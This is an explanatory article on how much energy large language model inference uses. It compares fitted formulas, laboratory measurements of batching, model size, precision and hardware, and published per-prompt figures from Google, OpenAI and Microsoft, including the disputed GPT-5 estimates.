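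A formula that assumes a fixed amount of energy per output token differed from the measured energy per token by an average of 130%. The average error was 31% for a formula that uses the input and output token counts and their product, and 1.8% for the paper's formula, which also uses the squares of the counts. These errors were calculated on the same data used to set each formula's coefficients, which favors the formula with the most coefficients, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

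The squared output term matters a lot when a thousand requests share each reading of the parameters, because the fixed energy per token becomes small and the growing caches account for most of the energy used. After a 64-token prompt, Llama 3.2 1B used 2.3 times as much energy per token for replies of 4,096 tokens as for replies of 256. For Falcon-RW 7B, whose design needs a much larger cache, the ratio was 8.6, so a reply sixteen times as long took almost 140 times the energy.

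Very short replies also use more energy per output token, because the energy used to read the prompt is spread over fewer tokens. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues therefore find a "sweet spot", usually at 128 to 256 output tokens, where energy per token is 33 times lower than in the worst case of a long prompt and a short answer. Stretching a 64-token summary to 256 tokens still raises its total energy use, even though it lowers the energy per token.

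Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, studied much longer inputs, from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. They ran Mistral Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and fitted a similar formula without the squared output term. For two H200 GPUs serving one request at a time, the formula gives 0.45 Wh for 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, 2.1 Wh for 100,000 input tokens and 5.9 Wh for 200,000. The squared part overtakes the linear part at about 35,000 tokens. A straight line fits parts of the shorter range reasonably well but underestimates the energy beyond about 150,000 tokens.

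The type of attention determines how sharply the curve bends. Mistral Small uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache. According to Erdil, this reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic, four times as much for the attention step in DeepSeek-V3. Other designs flatten the curve by limiting how far back each token can attend. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports that decoding energy rose by 17–18% between 128 and 1,800 tokens of context for two models with standard attention and by only 3–4% for two with newer designs.

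The 2026 work by Vartziotis and colleagues is less secure on model size. They describe energy as roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but their own figures rise faster. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, a factor of about 9, the estimated energy grows 14-fold and the measured energy 19-fold. Their estimates for a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply come within 5–27% of measured values, largely because they tuned the estimator to the same study they then compared it with. The estimator also counts six operations per parameter, the figure for training, and less than one full reading of the parameters per request, although a 500-token reply to a single user needs hundreds. Its totals may still be useful, but its split between arithmetic and memory isn't reliable.

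Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fit their formula to each model separately, so it cannot predict the energy use of a model they haven't measured. But their results show that efficiency doesn't depend on size alone. Qwen2 7B, which shares cached data among many attention heads, was only 18% less efficient than Llama 3.2 3B, which has less than half as many parameters.

### What outsiders still have to guess

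For a closed model, nearly every input to these formulas is a guess: total and active parameters, precision, attention type, chip, batch size and utilisation. The share of active parameters alone can change the result several-fold. If GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters but the same proportion active as DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion of 671 billion), Epoch's method would give about 0.07 Wh instead of 0.3 Wh.

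EcoLogits, a public tool for estimating the footprint of AI services, needs the number of active parameters and assumes a batch size. As Krupp and colleagues note, it has no term for the length of the input, so it would give similar results for a one-line question and a 200-page document if the answers were equally long.

Krupp and colleagues try to work around the missing information by timing replies. They sent the same prompts to Mistral's commercial service and to local set-ups, then used the measured energy of the local set-up with the closest timings as an estimate for the service. That set-up served one request at a time. A commercial service almost certainly runs larger batches on hardware that nobody outside has matched, so the estimate is probably too high. On the local set-up, the GPUs use 0.28 Wh just to write 500 tokens, almost as much as Epoch's whole estimate for a model with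 about seventeen times as many active parameters.

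## What laboratory measurements show about model size, task and batching

Anyone can download an open model, run it on a server and read the energy counter built into the chip, which leaves less to estimate. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for 46 models on seven tasks: conversation, hard science problems, code completion, questions about images, questions about videos, image generation and video generation. They varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, testing 1,858 configurations on NVIDIA's H100 and its successor, the B200.

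### How the main experiment measures energy

To imitate a busy service, the researchers send a server enough requests to fill the batch and keep it full. They exclude the start and end of each run because the batch is smaller then. To get the energy per reply, they multiply the average energy per output token by the average reply length, as in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, an earlier paper from the same group. New requests keep joining the batch, so the result includes the energy used to process their prompts.

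Using a sensor avoids the common error of assuming that a GPU always draws its rated power. In tests for the earlier paper, that assumption overstated the energy use of one small coding model by a factor of 4.1.

The results cover only the GPUs, not the server's processors and memory, spare machines or cooling. At Google, including these multiplies the energy by about 1.7. The experiment also assumes a constant queue of requests, and many of its comparisons use each model's lowest-energy configuration, which may be slower than a real service would accept. The figures are therefore closer to the best an operator could achieve than to what it would achieve on an average day. Chung and colleagues also don't report whether the answers were right.

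### Larger models

Within a family of dense models, energy per token rises with the number of parameters. Chung and colleagues found this when they measured the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, solving science problems on B200s.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, fitted a formula to the increase. They ran models from the older Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a single A100, the chip before the H100. Each model read 64 tokens and wrote 256, and the researchers subtracted the chip's idle power. If P is the number of parameters in billions, two formulas fit the energy per reply, in joules, almost equally well:

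- energy = 28.2 + 57.7 × P
- energy = 76.6 × P^0.91

The relationship is nearly linear. Under the second formula, doubling the parameters multiplies the energy by about 1.9.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't state the batch size for this test, but they probably ran one request at a time. Their first formula gives about 1.7 joules per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is between the 1.3 joules calculated for a single user on an H100 and the 2.66 joules, including idle power, that Luo and colleagues measured.

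Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B in batches of up to 512 requests. In conversation on a B200, it used 0.15 joules per token. The Qwen2.5 formula gives 3.3 joules per token for a 14-billion-parameter model, which is more than 20 times as much energy for a model less than half the size. The newer chip accounts for some of the difference, but batching must account for most of it. The formula is a reasonable guide to how energy grows with model size when one person has the chip to themselves, but it would greatly overstate the energy a large service uses.

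With larger batches, energy per token still grows a little more slowly than the parameter count. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model used 2.7 to 3.0 times as much energy per token as an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, with batches of up to 64. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured 0.14 joules per token for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B, or 3.7 times as much.

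*TokenPowerBench*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports a much weaker relationship between model size and energy. It covers models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and includes the energy used by the server's processors and memory. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-parameter version. This is far below a linear increase, which would have been 70-fold, although Niu and colleagues call the trend "super-linear". The increase was probably this small because they ran these models on the same server with four H100s. A 1-billion-parameter model leaves most of such a server idle, but the power the idle parts draw still counts towards the model's energy per token.

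Across different model families, size is a poor guide to energy use. In tests for *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small, with 7 billion parameters, used less energy at large batch sizes than Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion. Mini's key-value cache takes three times as much memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models with full batches and also measured only the GPUs. The rank correlation with energy use, where 1 would mean that two quantities always rise together, was 0.28 to 0.52 for active parameters and 0.70 to 0.79 for the number of tokens written.

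Yang and Armour also scored the answers on seven benchmarks. Of the 82 configurations in their main comparison, 61 used more energy than another that scored at least as well, by a median factor of 2.6 to 4.8 depending on the hardware. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B scored 77.6 with reasoning on and used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B, which scored 79.5 without reasoning. Among models that got more than 80% on a mathematics competition, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh (about 80 seconds of desktop use) to 50 Wh (about 45 minutes). Choosing a model for a task by its measured results can therefore save far more energy than choosing the smallest one.

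### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses less energy than a dense model of the same total size, but more than its active parameter count would suggest. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion for each token. Chung and colleagues found that the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token. If energy use depended only on active parameters, the dense model would have used about ten times as much.

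Total parameters still affect energy use for two reasons. A busy server reads nearly all of the model at every step, as Erdil's formula predicts. The whole model also has to fit in GPU memory, which leaves less room for the caches that make large batches possible. Qwen 3 235B A22B activates only 22 billion parameters, but it used more energy per token than the dense 32B model because it needed more GPUs.

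Limited GPU memory can raise the energy used per token by restricting batch size. One H100, which has 80 GB of memory, could handle only 64 requests at once when running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Adding a second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. Extra GPUs usually wasted energy when they didn't allow a larger batch. On B200s, adding GPUs at the same batch size increased energy per token in every comparison.

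Dividing the work among experts also has drawbacks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that choosing experts and other auxiliary steps took 19–28% of decoding time in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert also receives only some of the batch's tokens, so its calculations are too small to use the chip well.

A mixture-of-experts model is least efficient relative to a dense model when few people are using it. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, compared OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters, with a dense 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For a ten-token reply to a single user on an H200, OLMoE used 22.5 joules per token and the Llama model used 2.4. With 16 requests and longer prompts, the gap fell from a factor of 9.2 to 1.6, and OLMoE used less than half as much energy as a dense 8-billion-parameter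 model. The test software ran each expert separately, so the gap would probably be smaller on a commercial server.

Other results differ on which dense model is the fairest comparison. Niu and colleagues found that Mixtral 8×7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B used more energy than the dense Qwen3-8B, despite having fewer than half as many active parameters. The number of active parameters is therefore best treated as a lower limit on a model's effective size. A service approaches that limit only with large batches and good software.

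### Conversation and hard problems

The type of task can affect energy use more than the choice of model. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 for ordinary conversation with reasoning turned off, and for graduate-level science problems with reasoning turned on.

| | Conversation | Science problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11.2 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
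| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per reply | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The 23-fold gap is the product of three factors. The longer output multiplies the energy by 11.2. Each token also takes 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because the chip reads a longer cache to write it. The smaller batch, 128 requests instead of 512, multiplies the energy per token by another 1.4. If the science answers had differed only in length, they would have used about 1,060 joules each, less than half the measured figure.

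The batch has to shrink because the caches for long answers fill the GPU's memory. As a rough calculation, Qwen 3 32B needs about 0.26 megabytes of cache per token. If 128 science answers are on average half written, their caches take nearly 120 GB. The parameters take about another 65 GB, which uses up the B200's 180 GB. The caches for 512 half-written chat replies take only about 42 GB, plus whatever their prompts need.

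Multiplying by 1.7 to account for the rest of the data centre gives about 0.045 Wh for the chat reply and 1.0 Wh for the science problem. The desktop and monitor use those amounts in 2.4 seconds and 56 seconds respectively. Across all the models Chung and colleagues tested on these two tasks, a chat reply averaged 184 joules and a science problem 4,625 joules, 25 times as much.

These ratios combine the effect of a harder question with the effect of reasoning. Yang and Armour separated the two by giving the same questions to the same models with reasoning on and off. Across 44 pairs, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Reasoning produced the highest scores, but in each class of hardware a model without reasoning came within five points of the best score and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

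Very long answers use more energy per token than short ones. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran 16 requests together on Llama 3.1 8B, energy per token rose from 0.55 joules for 128-token replies to 2.36 joules for 8,192-token replies, so a reply 64 times as long used about 275 times as much energy.

Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, tested ten models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on programming tasks and found that three kept generating text after they had finished the answer. Stopping them at that point cut the energy used for code generation by 44–89% without reducing accuracy.

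Chung and colleagues found that prompts with images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per output token as text-only prompts, and prompts with video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. For a small model, this was mainly because the server's CPUs couldn't prepare the images and videos fast enough, so the GPU ran small batches and drew power while it waited.

Generating video uses the most energy, at 26,000 to 1.16 million joules per clip. The upper amount is enough to run the desktop and monitor for almost five hours.

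### Larger batches

Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Other experiments found factors from less than 2 to more than 70, mainly because they started from different batch sizes and used prompts of different lengths. For example, *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) reports that the largest batches tested used only 33–47% less energy per token than the smallest, in conversations that already had long histories.

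| Experiment | Change in batch size | Energy per token falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Singh and colleagues | 1 to 256 | 17–72 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | 1 to 64 | 43–47 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, 512-token prompt | 1 to 16 | 11 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, 4,096-token prompt | 1 to 16 | 3.7 |
| Niu and colleagues | 32 to 1,024 | 2–3 |
| *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, long histories | smallest to largest tested | 1.5–1.9 |

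The results are consistent with one another. Most of the saving from batching comes from the first few dozen requests, and the measured 43- to 47-fold drop is close to the calculated drop of just over 40-fold for a large model with a short context. Longer prompts reduce the saving because requests can't share their caches. The range that Chung and colleagues report looks modest because the smallest batches they discuss already hold 8 requests.

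The batch size at which energy per token stops falling depends on the model. Energy per token levelled off at about 512 requests for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 Coder, but was still falling for DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, at the largest batch that eight B200 GPUs could hold.

Larger batches slow the reply for each user. This is often acceptable for a chatbot, because people read more slowly than a GPU can generate text. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* set a limit of 100 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 7.5 words a second. The most efficient configuration within that limit used 44% less energy than the fastest one. Delays matter more for a coding tool, because a programmer may have to wait for the whole program before using any of it.

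Serving software determines how well requests combine into batches. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured 0.12 Wh per request when Llama 3.1 8B handled requests in sequence with a standard research library. With server software that adds new requests to the batch as they arrive, energy use fell to 0.0096 Wh per request, a 12.5-fold reduction.

They also report 0.0011 Wh when requests arrived exactly half a second apart, which would be a hundredfold saving. That figure is hard to believe, because they put the idle power of an H100 at about 120 W, and at that power the chip would use 0.017 Wh in half a second. The hundredfold figure must leave out most of the time the chip spent waiting, so the 12.5-fold saving is safer to use.

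### Newer chips

The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of the 72 language-model comparisons that Chung and colleagues made at equal limits on response time. The median saving was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

The H100 did best when users needed fast replies. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, two H100s served Qwen 3 30B A3B in batches of 128, while a single B200 was limited to batches of 64 and used more energy. Newer chips also saved less energy on images (a median of 15%) and video (4%) than on text.

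The choice of chip barely affects which models are efficient. Yang and Armour ran the same set of models on four kinds of hardware. Energy use varied by a factor of about four between the best and worst cases, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. A ranking from one laboratory's GPUs should therefore be useful to someone with different GPUs, if both use full batches.

### When lower precision uses more energy

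Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to read, and newer chips can do 8-bit arithmetic faster. But when Chung and colleagues compared the two formats on the same models and tasks, the 8-bit format often used more energy on small batches.

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy from using 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
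| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

An 8-bit model does extra work to convert and rescale numbers. A small batch has too little arithmetic for the chip's faster 8-bit units to make up for this, and the chip draws power while those units sit idle. In the worst case, the 8-bit version used 56% more energy. The table leaves out the largest Qwen 3 Coder model, for which 8-bit was worse at every batch size because of a limitation in the serving software at the time.

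Less efficient software can make the penalty much larger. Delavande and colleagues found that, at small batch sizes, 8-bit models often used two to three times as much energy per output token as 32-bit models. Their software converted the parameters back to a higher precision before each multiplication, which broke the work into many small steps with idle time between them.

Large services are more likely to benefit. Niu and colleagues measured savings of about 30% for Llama 3 405B, and Yang and Armour found savings of about a quarter with full batches and no measurable loss in scores. But a saving per token helps only if the model doesn't need more tokens to finish the task, and the 4-bit agent tested by Abkin and colleagues did need more.

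### Tests with one request at a time

Many published figures come from tests with a batch of one. AI Energy Score, a public rating run by the AI company Hugging Face, tests every model this way. Such tests are easy to repeat, but the energy used to read the parameters and to power the chip while its arithmetic units wait is all attributed to one request. Yang and Armour found that a batch of one used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as a full batch, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times depending on the model.

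*Small Talk, Big Impact*, also from Hugging Face, reports that Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 0.245 Wh per reply to conversations that ended with "thank you". The GPU used 0.202 Wh of that, or 727 joules. Qwen 3 32B has four times as many parameters, but its average chat reply took 95 joules in the experiment by Chung and colleagues. Besides the difference in batching, the smaller model ran on an older chip with research software, and stored each parameter in 32 bits, twice the usual size. Multiplying 0.245 Wh by the number of thank-you messages that people send to chatbots would therefore give a total several times too high for a model of that size on a busy service.

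Tests with one request are better for studying how a model works, since no other request affects the measurement. In the thank-you experiment, the GPU drew 684 W during prefill and 293 W during decoding, and energy grew almost linearly with both input and output length. With a single user, writing a token used about 35 times as much energy as reading one. That ratio is much smaller on a busy server, because batching makes decoding far more efficient but does little for prefill.

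Rankings from tests with a batch of one can also be wrong for a large service. Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit models look especially inefficient in these tests, although both usually save energy in large batches. A batch of one is realistic, however, for someone who is the only user of a model on their own computer.

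## What operators report for chat prompts

Laboratories can test open models under any load, but only the company running a service knows how full its batches are, which models it uses and how many of its machines are idle. Google has published measurements from its Gemini assistant, OpenAI has given a single number without explaining its method, and Microsoft has published a calculation that outsiders can repeat. Their figures for an ordinary text prompt range from 0.24 to 0.34 Wh.

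### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google published what they describe as the first measurements from a working AI service. They recorded the hourly average power of the accelerators, and of the host processors and memory, in the machines running Gemini's models. They also recorded how long machines were assigned to each model and how much of that time they were idle. They used the PUE of each data-centre campus to add the energy used for cooling and power conversion, then divided each model's total energy by the number of prompts it had answered. Each measurement lasted at least a day, so prompts left unfinished at the start or end had a negligible effect on the result.

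This method avoids dividing a batch's energy among its users, but it gives only one average per model.

These are the results for the median text prompt in May 2025.

| Component | Average of all sites | Most efficient tenth of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
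| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

The figure of 0.10 Wh for accelerators at the best sites is the closest to what a typical benchmark measures. Google's full figure is about 1.7 times the energy its accelerators use, but this multiplier may be too low for other companies. Ostrovsky writes that chips use less than half of the power in an AI data centre and that much of the rest goes to cooling, whereas accelerators account for 58% of Google's full figure, and cooling and power conversion together for only 8%.

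### A 33-fold fall in one year

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models account for a factor of 23 and better use of machines for a factor of 1.4, which multiply to about 32.

The improvements to the models include mixture-of-experts designs, number formats with fewer bits, and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Google used distillation to make Gemini Flash, its faster and cheaper model. The company also uses speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less computing drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. To reduce idle time, it moves models between machines as demand changes. Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much each contributed.

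The fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, as much as the desktop and monitor use in seven minutes. That is well above the 3 Wh that critics were citing for ChatGPT at the time, an estimate that Google's 2025 figure seemed to refute.

Part of the fall may come from how Google defines the median, as the average energy per prompt for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a service has a large model that averages 6 Wh and a small one that averages 0.3 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts drops from 55% to 45%, the median falls from 6 to 0.3 Wh, a factor of 20, but the mean falls by only 17%. Google hasn't said whether the middle prompt moved to a smaller model during the year. If it did, the typical user's prompt used much less energy by the end of the year, but the company's mean energy use per prompt fell by less than the headline figure.

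Outside evidence also suggests that the 33-fold fall doesn't apply to AI models in general. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER, a set of energy estimates for closed models. The estimates show no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Both results can be right, because a service can send most of its prompts to small, efficient models while its newest large models use as much energy as the old ones did.

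### OpenAI's 0.34 Wh

OpenAI's figure for the average ChatGPT query is about 0.34 Wh. It comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post on the personal blog of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The post mentions the figure in a single parenthetical sentence and doesn't explain how it was calculated.

Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists details that readers would need to use the number but that the post omits. They include which model the number covers, whether it includes cooling, networking or training, and whether a query means one exchange or a whole conversation.

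How Altman's figure compares with Microsoft's depends on what he meant by "average". If he meant a typical query, his figure is close to Microsoft's median of 0.31 Wh. If he meant total energy divided by the number of queries, it should be compared with the mean in Microsoft's model, 0.73 Wh, and OpenAI's service would use less than half as much energy per query as that model predicts. At the 2.5 billion queries a day that ChatGPT reportedly received in July 2025, Altman's figure gives a daily total of 0.85 GWh, and Microsoft's mean gives 1.8 GWh.

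### Microsoft's estimate from open models

Oviedo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026, all work for Microsoft, but they didn't measure Microsoft's service. They estimated what large open models would use on busy servers, from published data on how fast those servers produce tokens:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

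A 300-token reply from DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, uses an estimated 0.56 Wh, or 0.67 Wh at a PUE of 1.2. The estimate assumes a server with ten H100s that draws about 8.75 kW and generates 1,300 tokens a second across all users.

Server power, PUE and reply length all vary in practice, so Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of them. Every prompt had 500 tokens, and half of the replies had fewer than 300. The median energy per query was 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B. The headline figure, a median of 0.31 Wh, combines these two models with a third that has 253 billion parameters. The middle half of the simulated queries for all three models used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

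Measurements of the same models give lower figures because most count only the GPUs. For Llama 3.1 405B, two sets of measurements adjusted to the same hardware and precision both came to 0.21 Wh.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes servers are full. Its speeds come from benchmarks of saturated machines, and even those disagree. For Llama 3.1 405B with the same input and output lengths, one source gives 2,050 tokens a second and another 3,662, which changes the estimated energy by a factor of 1.8. Still, anyone can check these inputs, unlike the figures from Google or OpenAI. The three estimates use different boundaries and kinds of average, so their close agreement supports the order of magnitude but not the second digit.

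### Long reasoning queries

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that reasoning replies of around 5,000 tokens use a median of 3.9 Wh (interquartile range 2.15 to 7.05 Wh), nearly 13 times the figure for an ordinary query.

A small share of long queries can use most of the energy. In the Microsoft model, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh. If 10% of them are long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and the long ones account for about 60% of it. A share of about 8% is enough to double the original total. Oviedo and colleagues chose 10% because long replies would then make up roughly half of all tokens, which matches public data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

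The estimate for long queries is probably too low. The calculation assumes that a server writes the 10,000th token as fast as the 4,000th, but real servers slow down as their caches grow. It also leaves out the energy that agents use to run tools and manage long contexts.

However, Oviedo and colleagues expect better models, serving software and hardware to cut energy per query by a combined factor of 8 to 20. Even a cautious 1.5- to 3-fold improvement would reduce the 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh, close to the total without long queries. These projections are based on published results for separate techniques, some of which may overlap. More efficient replies could also lead people to ask for more and longer ones.

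### What a median leaves out

Critics object that a median does not show heavy use. Elsworth and colleagues themselves say that small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they are long or because they go to models that run on underused machines.

The gap between the mean and the median depends on how many prompts are heavy. If 2% of Gemini prompts used 3.9 Wh each and the rest used 0.24 Wh, the mean would be 0.31 Wh, about 30% above the published median. If 10% used 3.9 Wh, the mean would be 0.61 Wh, two and a half times the median. The median is therefore a poor basis for calculating Google's total energy use, but a much better one for estimating the energy used by someone who asks short questions. It is of little use for coding agents. CLEER estimates that a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same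 model.

### The undisclosed mix of models

Google doesn't disclose which models answer Gemini prompts or how long the replies are, and neither does OpenAI for ChatGPT, so users can't work out from the companies' figures how much energy a particular model uses. Microsoft calculated medians for ordinary queries ranging from 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a tenfold difference between open models that people might use for the same question.

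CLEER estimates that one closed model can use more than 30 times as much energy as another on the same task. On average, the most capable versions, such as Anthropic's Opus, use nearly four times as much energy as the lightweight ones, such as Haiku. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about a fifth of comparisons.

CLEER relies partly on operators' figures, so it is not an independent check on them. The Sustainable AI Group tested more than 20 open models, matched each closed model to open ones that perform similarly, and calibrated the results against what companies have disclosed. Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, whose power use outsiders cannot measure, so the estimates for Gemini start from Google's figure for its accelerators. CLEER's estimates also use a different boundary from Google's. According to the Sustainable AI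 Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, they include host servers, idle capacity and cooling, with a default PUE of 1.45 compared with Google's 1.09.

### How much training adds

Google's and Microsoft's per-prompt figures leave out training, and Altman doesn't say whether his includes it. Epoch AI's July 2026 figure, from Ostrovsky, is about 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot and includes a share of the energy used in development.

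Ostrovsky doesn't split the 0.6 Wh between answering and development, but Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) provides a basis for estimating the split. It gives roughly 0.3 Wh for a typical GPT-4o query, excluding training. Both Epoch estimates assume about 10¹⁴ operations per reply. If answering still uses around 0.3 Wh, development accounts for about half of the 0.6 Wh.

Most of that addition would come from experiments and abandoned models. The final training run uses less than a quarter of the computing for development. If it also uses less than a quarter of the energy, it would add less than about 0.08 Wh per message.

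Leaving out training therefore understates a prompt's energy use by about half, but for a widely used model it doesn't change the order of magnitude.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide when to publish and what to count. Google published its figure after its energy use per prompt had fallen 33-fold, so it reported 0.24 Wh instead of about 8 Wh.

Google chose a wide boundary for measuring energy, which raised its figure, but its choices for carbon and water lowered those results. The company reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, of which electricity accounts for 0.023 grams. The electricity figure is reduced to reflect the clean energy Google buys. At the average emissions of the grids where its data centres operate, electricity would account for 0.083 grams, 3.6 times as much.

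Google's water figure, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, covers only cooling at its data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers object that it leaves out the water power plants use. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, use a US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for off-site electricity generation. At that rate, power plants add roughly 0.75 millilitres, for a total of about 1 millilitre, or twenty drops.

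The Energy Institute reports that an audit by the French company Mistral of its Large 2 model gives emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token reply, but no energy figure. That is nearly 40 times Google's carbon figure. The difference is a poor guide to relative energy use, because emissions also depend on the source of the electricity and on how much of the model's life cycle each company counts.

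Operators choose which figures to publish, which is a good reason to doubt comparisons between companies. The estimate that a short reply uses a few tenths of a watt-hour is less doubtful, because independent measurements of open models on busy servers give similar results.

Google doesn't appear to have replaced its August 2025 figures, since Mukherjee was still discussing the water figure in November 2026. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (late September 2026) reports that no AI company had disclosed how its models compare in energy use.

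### Why estimates for GPT-5 reached 18 to 40 Wh

The best-known high estimate is for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The AI lab at the University of Rhode Island, where Jegham works, estimated an average of just over 18 Wh per query and up to 40 Wh for a 1,000-token reply. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*, the researchers timed the model's responses and multiplied the time by their estimate of the hardware's power draw.

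Jegham and colleagues describe the method in detail for earlier models:

energy = (time to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × the request's share of server power × PUE

The estimates are based on eight requests sharing a server, so each request to a large model accounts for about 0.7 kW, including the data centre's overhead. If the lab used the same settings for GPT-5, an 18 Wh query took about a minute and a half to answer, and a 40 Wh query took more than three minutes.

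Responses that slow suggest the model reasoned at length before answering. The fair comparison is therefore with Microsoft's 3.9 Wh for long queries, not its 0.31 Wh for ordinary ones. This reduces the gap from a factor of about 60 to a factor of 5.

Batch size could explain the rest. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight requests per batch because most services return the first token in under a second, which in earlier tests was consistent with batches of 4 to 16. This is weak evidence, because a modern server can process a new prompt quickly while generating replies for hundreds of other users. The estimate uses observed response times, which stay the same whatever batch size is assumed, so doubling the assumed batch size roughly halves the estimated energy. With 64 requests per server instead of eight, 18 Wh becomes about 2.3 Wh. The formula also counts any time a request spends in a queue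 as computing time.

The lab also guessed at the hardware, assuming servers with H100s or the similar H200s. Tom's Hardware points out that the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can be up to four times as fast.

The method doesn't always give high results. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a 300-token reply from GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh, which is within Microsoft's range. A figure of 18 Wh is also possible for a hard problem on older chips. The lab's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 20.9 Wh, just inside the interquartile range of 4.3 to 21.7 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues give for the model on long queries.

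Applying the average to all of ChatGPT's traffic is the least plausible step. At 2.5 billion queries a day, 18 Wh each would total 45 GWh a day, more than 50 times the total implied by Altman's figure. But GPT-5 routes easy questions to models or modes that use less computing, so most queries would need far less than a minute and a half of reasoning. Altman's figure is no guide to GPT-5's energy use either, because he gave it before the model was released.

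Oviedo and colleagues say that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20, but they are criticising figures other than the Rhode Island estimates. One is AI Energy Score's measurement of Llama 3.1 70B with one request at a time, which comes to about 1.0 Wh after an adjustment for precision, while Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh. They also criticise the International Energy Agency's estimates of 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B and 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, compared with their own 0.06 and 0.63 Wh. According to Oviedo and colleagues, those figures assume no batching. The Rhode Island method does assume batching, but probably too little.

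### The figures in desktop time

A 0.3 Wh prompt uses as much energy as a desktop and monitor use in about 16 seconds, or a laptop alone in 77 seconds.

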